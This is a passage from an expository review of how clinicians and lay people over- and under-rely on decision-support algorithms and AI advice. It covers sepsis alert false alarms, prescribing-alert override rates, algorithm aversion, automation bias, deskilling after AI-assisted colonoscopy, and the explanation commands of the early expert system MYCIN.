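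These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston that had not adjusted the model to their own patients. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction. The count by patient suits a hospital that puts a flagged patient on a watch list once, while the count by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences when every alert requires a response.

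By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues measured whether the new model's alerts reduced deaths, so the benefit side of the rule remains uncertain.

### Override rates for prescribing alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the drug warnings that hospital software shows them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts, such as those about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average of 79.8 percent for drug interaction alerts.

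An override rate alone cannot show whether doctors underuse alerts, because it does not show which alerts were worth following. Suppose 10 out of 100 alerts are worth following. A doctor who dismisses only the 90 useless ones has the same 90% override rate as a doctor who dismisses all 10 useful ones and 80 useless ones.

Researchers have to examine the overrides themselves to tell these doctors apart. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatient prescribing, in a study summarised by HealthExec in *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53 percent, and the researchers classified about half of those overrides as appropriate. The 2020 review gives the results by type of alert. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were not appropriate.

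| Type of alert | Override rate (%) | Appropriate overrides (% of overrides) | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or preferred substitute drug | 85 | 57 | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79 | 39 | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 12 | 69 |
| Allergy | 77 | 92 | 6 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60 | 12 | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29 | 82 | 5 |

Prescribers overrode kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate. Nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Most of the kidney overrides were inappropriate. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would miss this difference. A hospital with these results should probably remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why prescribers were dismissing the kidney alerts.

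Whether an override counts as appropriate depends heavily on who judges it and how. Reviewers usually compared the prescriber's stated reason with guidelines and the patient's chart. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but results varied widely between studies. Two studies of intensive care in 2016 and 2017 found that doctors overrode about nine in ten interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82 percent of those overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Differences between the alerts may explain part of that gap, but the reviewers' standards probably explain some of it too. The most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient, but they can select that reason from a menu without then doing the monitoring.

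Some of these overrides did harm patients. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked at adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. That is good evidence of underuse, but from a minority of the studies. Similarly, only 5 of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes, and the figures for inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent.

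Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because there are too many or most are irrelevant. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 22 systematic reviews it examined recorded whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that users with alert fatigue would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. When rates differ by type, as in Nanji's study, users may be judging some alerts correctly and misjudging others. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, which would distinguish doctors who have stopped paying attention from those who never had reason to follow the alerts.

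### Formulas against experts

A long line of research in psychology suggests that people should override advice much less than they do. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. He found roughly twenty studies, on outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

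In that meta-analysis, the formulas kept their advantage over experienced judges, and the experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. Both findings count against the usual defence of overriding, that an experienced professional knows things the formula does not. More facts help only if a person gives each one the right weight, and people tend to give vivid facts too much. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, add that clinicians who can see a formula's answer and are free to depart from it make too many exceptions, so their corrections do more harm than good.

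This research is compatible with the record of false alarms. Meehl asked who predicts better, but whether to act on a prediction also depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting. A doctor can accept that a flagged patient has a 12 percent chance of sepsis, and even that no doctor could estimate it better, and still decide that 12 percent is too low to justify a particular treatment. Meehl's findings do count against dismissing the alert because the patient "doesn't look septic", unless that impression has proved reliable in the past.

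The formulas in these studies had also usually been shown to work on cases like the ones they were predicting. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in many hospitals than in its developer's tests, and professionals have no reason to defer to a formula that performs poorly. The psychological evidence therefore applies best where somebody has checked the software locally and the professional's only reason for overriding it is general judgement.

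### When people and AI decide together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options, such as classifying an image. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed signs of gains, but the experiments included far fewer of these tasks.

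People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, on sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task seem better able to tell which advice to reject. Participants who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good basis for overriding the AI, and doing so lowered accuracy overall.

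The average result doesn't establish that doctors should always follow better software. In most of these experiments, the person sees the same material as the AI or less, whereas a doctor at the bedside may have facts that never reached the computer. The experiments also predate today's assistants, which are much more accurate on many tasks. Higher accuracy leaves fewer errors for a person to catch, so overriding at the old rate would now do more damage.

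Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, gave nine primary care doctors 200 written cases. Each doctor wrote a plan, saw one from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and could then revise their own. The share of plans that met published recommendations rose from 50.5 to 70 percent. On a larger set of cases from the same source, even the weakest Gemini model in the study met the standard 71.6 percent of the time without searching the web. The comparison is rough, but the doctors with AI probably did no better than the AI alone, as in the earlier experiments.

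They relied on it differently depending on how well they knew the field:

| Type of case | Plans left unchanged (%) | Met the standard before AI (%) | Met the standard after AI (%) | Plans that got better / worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 22.1 | 61 | 74 | 16.8 / 5.3 |
| Specialist care | 7.5 | 30 | 60 | 41.5 / 1.9 |

Doctors kept their own plan about three times as often in the familiar clinic cases as in the specialist ones. Their initial plans were better in the familiar cases and the advice had less to add, so this is the pattern calibrated reliance should produce. However, only 21 plans went unchanged in the clinic cases and 4 in the specialist ones, and some may have gone unchanged because the AI agreed with them. The scoring also rewards completeness, and doctors often gained marks by adding tests or possible diagnoses. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that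 language models tend to recommend more testing and referral than doctors do, at considerable cost. A doctor who applies the threshold rule and leaves out a test because it is unlikely to change the treatment may lose marks.

Base rates cause trouble for users as well as designers. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the British public to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. The participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data full of dengue cases, but the advice participants saw was right half the time in both versions. Participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 55 percent of the time with the balanced version, but only 12 percent of the time with the version that kept suggesting dengue.

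Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as underuse by people who had noticed a systematic error, but part of that underuse looks reasonable. Dengue was far more common in the experiment than its description of the disease implied, so someone who took that description seriously should have rejected most advice to diagnose it. More worryingly, the skewed advice still influenced people. It doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold after seeing advice, and over time they chose dengue more often even before any advice appeared. People can therefore reject most of a system's recommendations and still come to overestimate how common a disease is.

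### When extra knowledge justifies an override

Meehl himself described the clearest case for departing from a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, because the broken leg is certain, bears directly on the outcome, and was not taken into account by the equation. Similarly, a doctor has good reason to override a drug interaction alert if the patient has safely taken both drugs together for years and the alert program had no access to that history. A feeling that this patient is different is a much weaker reason, since experts have that feeling too often.

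Most extra facts are less decisive than a broken leg, and the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases shows how strong one must be to justify overriding the software. The software and the person disagreed in 260 cases, and the software was right in 180 of them. Suppose the person notices some fact, such as a faulty reading in the record, in 18 of those 180 cases and in 32 of the 80 where the software was wrong. Overriding whenever the fact is present would give 914 correct decisions, compared with 900 for always following the software. If the fact were present in only 16 of the 80 cases, overriding would give 898. The fact would still be twice as common when the software was wrong (20% versus 10%), but it would have to be more than 2.25 times as common for overriding to help, because the software was right in 180 of the disagreements and the person in only 80.

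Nobody can work out such a ratio from memory, but a hospital could estimate it by recording the reason for each override and checking later which reasons had correctly identified the software's errors. The required ratio rises as the software improves. If the software were right in 95 percent of cases and the person still in 80 percent, with independent errors, the software would be right 4.75 times as often as the person when they disagreed, so a fact that used to justify an override might no longer do so.

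## How trust in advice forms and goes wrong

A hospital with good records can work out how often a program is right when doctors disagree with it. An individual doctor usually has to judge from a few remembered cases, what colleagues say about the program, and how good they think their own judgement is. Any of these can mislead, so doctors can trust the program too much or too little.

### Two frameworks for reliance

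Parasuraman and Riley divide how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* means choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is roughly overuse, and it leads people to miss a machine's failures or make skewed decisions. *Disuse* is underuse, and a common cause is false alarms, which often occur because designers have not considered how rare the condition is. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will then perform, and leave the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so users are not always at fault when a system is used badly.

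A later analysis, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, classifies the mistakes behind these failures. People may not realise they can choose between using the machine and doing the task themselves (a recognition error), misjudge how well each option would work (an appraisal error), or knowingly pick the worse one (an action error). Only appraisal errors are about trust. A better track record will not help a doctor who doesn't know that the program covers the case, or one who expects it to be right but overrides it for fear of blame.

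Lee and See describe three aspects of how well trust matches a machine's ability. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits that ability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when ability changes. It is poor if someone trusts a program that is right 95 percent of the time barely more than one that is right 60 percent of the time. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment. A doctor who relies on a program's allergy warnings but not its dose calculations has functional specificity, and one who trusts it less on a day when lab results are late has temporal specificity. Calibration in this sense is not enough for calibrated reliance, because someone can have the right amount of trust on average and still follow the wrong advice.

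People base their trust on what the machine has done (its *performance*), how it works (its *process*) and what its designers built it for (its *purpose*). New users haven't seen the machine perform, so they often start with purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a written description of the automation's purpose was enough to give operators high initial trust. Trust that rests on only one of these bases tends to be fragile.

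### Learning from too few cases

According to Lee and See, people who start with unreliable automation continue to trust it less after it improves, whereas trust holds up better when reliable automation gets worse. Hearsay can also substitute for experience. False alarms normally make people respond more slowly to later warnings, but in one experiment a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this effect.

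A fault reduces trust most right away and its effect then fades, so trust lags behind changes in the machine. Doctors who learned to dismiss the first version of a sepsis model may therefore keep dismissing a better one for some time. In one set of experiments, an equation that included this lag accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how operators relied on automation. Small, unpredictable faults damaged trust more than a large, constant error, because people can learn to work around a constant error.

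People also tend to do a task by hand when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine. In one study, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Choosing this way is sensible if people's confidence matches their skill, but it often doesn't. In another experiment, people were more confident in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

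Even someone with accurate self-knowledge needs a lot of feedback to judge the software's advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the software and the person disagreed in 26 percent, so it would take about 38 cases to see ten disagreements. The software is right in 69 percent of disagreements in the long run, but even if the person learned the true answer every time, there would be a 16 percent chance that the software was right in no more than five of the ten. If the person learned the true answer in only one disagreement in five, collecting the same evidence would take about 190 cases.

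People often find out whether advice was right only years later, or never. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that financial and political forecasts may take years to test, and that an employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed.

An unlucky start can then become permanent, because people who distrust a tool stop using it and so see nothing that could change their minds. Lee and See describe this loop and its opposite, in which people check a trusted machine less often, miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more. A program that displays its advice unasked partly avoids the first loop, since users who still read the advice can observe its track record without following it.

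### Abandoning a better algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on underuse, five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

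Choosing the model would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among people who had seen only its results and 3.04 among people who had seen no results. People's confidence in themselves fell less when they saw their own errors, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that difference could be due to chance. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. When people were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

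Participants had reason to lose confidence in this model. Its forecasts were off by about 22 or 23 percentiles on average, while guessing the 50th percentile for every student would be off by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. Their mistake was to keep so much confidence in their own forecasts, which were off by almost 27 and were probably worse than guessing the middle every time.

Aversion was weaker when the model was clearly better than the participants. In two of the studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. Seeing both sets of forecasts still made people less likely to choose the model, but the reported test statistics imply correlations of 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.38 in the first study. The participants also differed, since the airline studies recruited people online and the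 first study used a university laboratory. But a later series of experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar pattern, with aversion disappearing as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 percent of participants who had to use its forecasts unchanged, and by 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

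In a second experiment, with 816 people online, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47 percent to about 70 percent. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose the model. On average, people used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. They also made more accurate forecasts than people who couldn't adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more willing to use an algorithm again.

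Doctors and managers can usually depart from advisory software, so they have more freedom than these participants. The limit on adjustments helped keep forecasts accurate. People who could change the model's forecasts without limit moved them by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 among those who chose the model with a limit of 10. Such a limit would be harmful when a doctor knows a decisive fact that the program lacks, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

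### When people prefer algorithms

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise. The advice was the average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from people or from an algorithm. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards it if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 percent if they thought people had. The figures were 37 and 21 percent for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38 and 26 percent for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

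The two groups' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no results also favoured the model or were about evenly split. Preference for the algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task in an experiment with 403 people, far more chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement than over their own.

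| Choice | What people knew about the algorithm's errors | Chose the algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or another participant (Logg and colleagues) | Nothing | 88 |
| Algorithm or oneself (Logg and colleagues) | Nothing | 66 |
| Algorithm or oneself, laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 32 |
| Algorithm or oneself, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 47 |
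| Adjustable algorithm or oneself, laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Average error | 76 |

The papers used different tasks, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable. Still, much of what looks like aversion to algorithms seems to be attachment to one's own opinion, since people also give too little weight to other people's advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice combined 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. Participants should have moved almost all the way to the algorithm's answer and about halfway to the individual's. They moved 34 percent of the way to the algorithm's answer and 24 percent of the way to the individual's, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

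Professionals may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in American national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Among participants given algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy result is less certain than the finding that professionals discounted advice, because it rests on only three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them.

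Averages also hide differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

### Accepting wrong advice

Much of the older evidence on overuse comes from people supervising machines. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In laboratory simulations, people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to watch it caught almost all of them. Automation bias therefore depends heavily on how busy people are. Experienced pilots missed failures too. Some automation bias may be sensible, since checking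 takes time and a reliable machine seldom needs it.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do with poor advice. The researchers' AI system recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices had better statistically estimated outcomes overall than the treating doctors' choices, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Each doctor decided one randomly chosen case without AI and saw advice in one of three formats on the others.

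| Advice shown | Best-rated treatment chosen (%) | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3 | 31.8 |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9 | 31.2 |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9 | 43.2 |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also scored higher than doctors without AI, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). But poor recommendations still influenced them. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8 percent of decisions, compared with 8.0 percent for doctors who had not seen it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. A list of treatments to avoid also misled doctors. When the list wrongly included good treatments, the share of doctors choosing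 a listed treatment fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

The two formats with several options were meant to protect doctors' independence, and neither improved their decisions. Some doctors were frustrated to see conflicting options presented with similar confidence. Others wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do.

The 2026 trial in which primary care doctors revised their plans after seeing Gemini's reveals little about how often people accept wrong answers from a language model. Only 5.3 percent of the plans for clinic cases got worse, but that is a share of all those plans, not just those where Gemini was wrong. If Gemini rarely gave bad advice, the figure could be low even if doctors accepted everything it wrote.

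### Advice that changes a decision without being followed

Doctors in the sepsis experiment often chose a treatment close to, but not the same as, the recommended one. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the possible treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and blood-pressure drugs along the other, and counted a choice as adjacent if it was one step from the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, doctors who saw it chose adjacent treatments 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for doctors who did not see it. When the recommendation was good, doctors who saw it chose adjacent treatments less often, 21.3 percent of the time compared with 48.7 percent. After poor advice, adjacent choices were much more likely than more distant ones to be the best-rated treatment.

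Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that doctors selectively improved weak advice, probably because it prompted them to reconsider the case. One doctor wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me", but only seven of the 158 doctors who left comments described thinking harder. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that doctors compromised with the advice without recognising which of it was bad. Suppose every doctor moved one step towards the recommendation, whatever its quality. Unaided doctors already chose treatments close to the good recommendations, so one step would take many of them from an adjacent treatment to the recommended one. Their choices were further from the poor recommendations, so one step would often take them only to an adjacent treatment.

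A hospital log would record choices close to the recommended one as overrides, even though the advice had influenced many of them. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a program has little effect.

### Repeated use and loss of skill

Most trials treat the effect of advice as constant from the first case to the last. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour. They separate four effects. To illustrate them, suppose that doctors get 70 percent of cases right if they have never used a program, 80 percent when they first use it, 74 percent after months of use, and 66 percent if it is then taken away.

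- The *immediate effect* is the change on first use: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- The *habituation effect* is the difference between long use and first use: 74 − 80 = −6.
- The *global effect* compares long use with never having had the program: 74 − 70 = +4. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have lost the program with doctors who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4.

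A short trial of this program would find a gain of 10 points, although the lasting gain was 4. Many trials instead randomly choose which of each doctor's cases come with advice. If doctors in such a trial changed as much as in the example, the trial would eventually show 74 percent with advice and 66 percent without it, a gain of 8 points. Half of that gain would come from the doctors having become worse at working without the program.

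The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the fall, so it could be small or very large. The fall remained in an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex.

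Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the drop in detection surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The study can't establish that, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI over the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so heavier workloads might explain the drop. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

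It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before the AI arrived and 0.28 afterwards. Multiplying these averages by the detection rates gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. The growths that doctors missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

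The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" for the same kind of AI. The Polish result is a good reason to test whether using AI in colonoscopy erodes skill, which is plausible but not yet established.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could settle such questions. Some doctors would always have the program, some would never have it, some would get it at different times, and others would start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers could then compare doctors who had lost the program with doctors who had never had it in the same month, which would keep the effects of a busy season from being mistaken for a loss of skill. So far, they have tested the design only in simulations.

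### Why one level of trust cannot correct both errors

A user can both overuse and underuse the same program if it is good at some tasks and poor at others. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 95 percent of common cases but only 60 percent of unusual ones, while a doctor is right in 80 percent of both. The doctor would underuse the program by overruling it in common cases and overuse it by deferring to it in unusual ones.

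| When the doctor follows the program in a disagreement | Common cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Half the time | 875 | 700 | 1,575 |
| Always | 950 | 600 | 1,550 |
| Always in common cases, never in unusual ones | 950 | 800 | 1,750 |

The doctor who follows the program half the time underuses it in common cases and overuses it in unusual ones. A campaign to build trust would gain up to 75 correct decisions in common cases and lose up to 100 in unusual ones. Warnings about the program's errors would do the reverse. A doctor who trusts the program equally in all cases gets at most 1,600 right, while one who knows where it is weak gets 1,750. In Lee and See's terms, the first doctor's trust needs more functional specificity.

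Self-confidence can lead people to rely on advice in the wrong cases. Doctors are likely to feel surest of themselves in common cases, where this program is much better than they are, and least sure in unusual ones, where they should ignore it. The sepsis system also gave its weakest advice in some of the complex cases where doctors would most want help.

A generally trusting attitude may not be the main source of overuse. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while less complacent people caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

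Practice without the machine may help more than a general warning. In a flight simulation, people who did one automated monitoring task themselves for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Doctors using advisory software could similarly decide some cases alone, then see how they and the program each did on each kind of case.

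## Whether explanations help people rely on advice correctly

Doctors can learn where a program is weak by comparing its results with their own, but this takes many cases. An explanation might help within a single case by letting the doctor check whether the reasons for the advice fit the patient. Early designers of medical software also hoped explanations would make doctors more willing to use it, since they believed doctors had rejected previous programs because those programs could not justify their advice.

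### How MYCIN explained itself

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, credits a 1973 essay by Gorry with shaping their thinking. Gorry had worked at MIT on a program that advised on kidney failure, and he argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it explained its reasons in terms a physician could follow. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders recall being convinced that purely statistical programs were rejected largely because they gave no explanations. They admit that this was intuition, since only a controlled study in a clinic could have tested it. The idea is still common. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, holds that clinicians must be able to interpret AI recommendations before they will trust them.

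MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a programmer could type a command to see which rule had led the program to ask its current question. The team then made MYCIN translate its rules into English and added two commands for doctors, WHY and HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. When a rule required another fact, finding that fact became a new goal. MYCIN recorded every goal, the rules it tried for each one, and whether each rule succeeded or failed. WHY moved up this record towards the main goal, such as identifying an organism, and HOW moved down it towards the evidence.

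In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN replied that it was trying to determine the organism's category and displayed the rule it was using. It had already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result from a standard stain) and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give strong evidence (a certainty factor of 0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae family. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN replied that knowing the category would help to identify the organism. The user then typed HOW to ask about two of the established facts. MYCIN answered "You said so" for the stain result, which the user had entered, and named the rule from which it had inferred that the organism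 could live with or without oxygen.

These explanations accurately showed the rules the program had used. A doctor could trace a strange conclusion back to a mistyped test result or an unsuitable rule. But the rules often left out the medical reason behind them. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the example of a rule for prescribing carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic. The rule did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections. An expert would already know this, but a novice could read the whole rule and still be unable to judge whether it was right.

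### What doctors said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and 61 were other doctors who taught at Stanford or practised nearby. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on advisory programs from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| The program should... | Rank (of 15) | Average rating |
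|---|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1 | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 2 | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 3 | 0.99 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 9 | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | 13 | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | 14 | −0.45 |

The doctors were more willing to accept mistakes than unexplained advice. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was very accurate. The survey can't establish that, because it asked doctors what they would want and did not observe them using such a program. Nearly half of the doctors had no experience with computers. The doctors ranked ease of use ninth, although the effort of using MYCIN was one of the main reasons its builders gave for keeping it off the wards.

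MYCIN could explain its advice and still went unused, so the ability to explain is not enough to get a program into use. Its builders expected doctors to reject it for what they call mundane reasons. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy, and most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. Doctors on the wards never saw the explanations, so MYCIN's disuse doesn't show that the explanations were worthless.

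### What an explanation lets a user check

Most current AI systems have no written rules to display, so their designers explain the advice in other ways. The main ones allow different kinds of check:

- *Highlighted features* mark the parts of the input that most affected the answer, such as words in a review or areas of an X-ray. The user can check whether the system relied on something relevant, but not whether it drew the right conclusion from it.
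- *Similar cases* are past examples that resemble the current one or strongly influenced the answer. The user can check whether they are alike in the ways that matter, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject.
- *Written reasons* present an argument for the answer. The user can compare each statement with the evidence and see whether the conclusion follows.

Any of these checks takes effort, and a user can avoid it by simply accepting the advice. Suppose that a right answer is worth *V*, doing the task from scratch costs *t*, checking the explanation costs *e*, and the advice is wrong with probability *q*. Suppose also that checking always reveals an error and that the person, having found one, can do the task correctly. Accepting everything is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* on average. Checking first, and redoing the task only when the advice is wrong, is worth *V* − *e* − *qt*. Checking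 is the better policy when

*e* < *q*(*V* − *t*).

It is also better than doing every task from scratch when *e* < (1 − *q*)*t*. For example, suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of someone's time, the task takes five minutes, and the advice is wrong one time in five.

| What the person does | Average value, less time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 8.0 |
| Checks an explanation that takes 30 seconds | 8.5 |
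| Checks an explanation that takes two minutes | 7.0 |
| Does every task from scratch | 5.0 |

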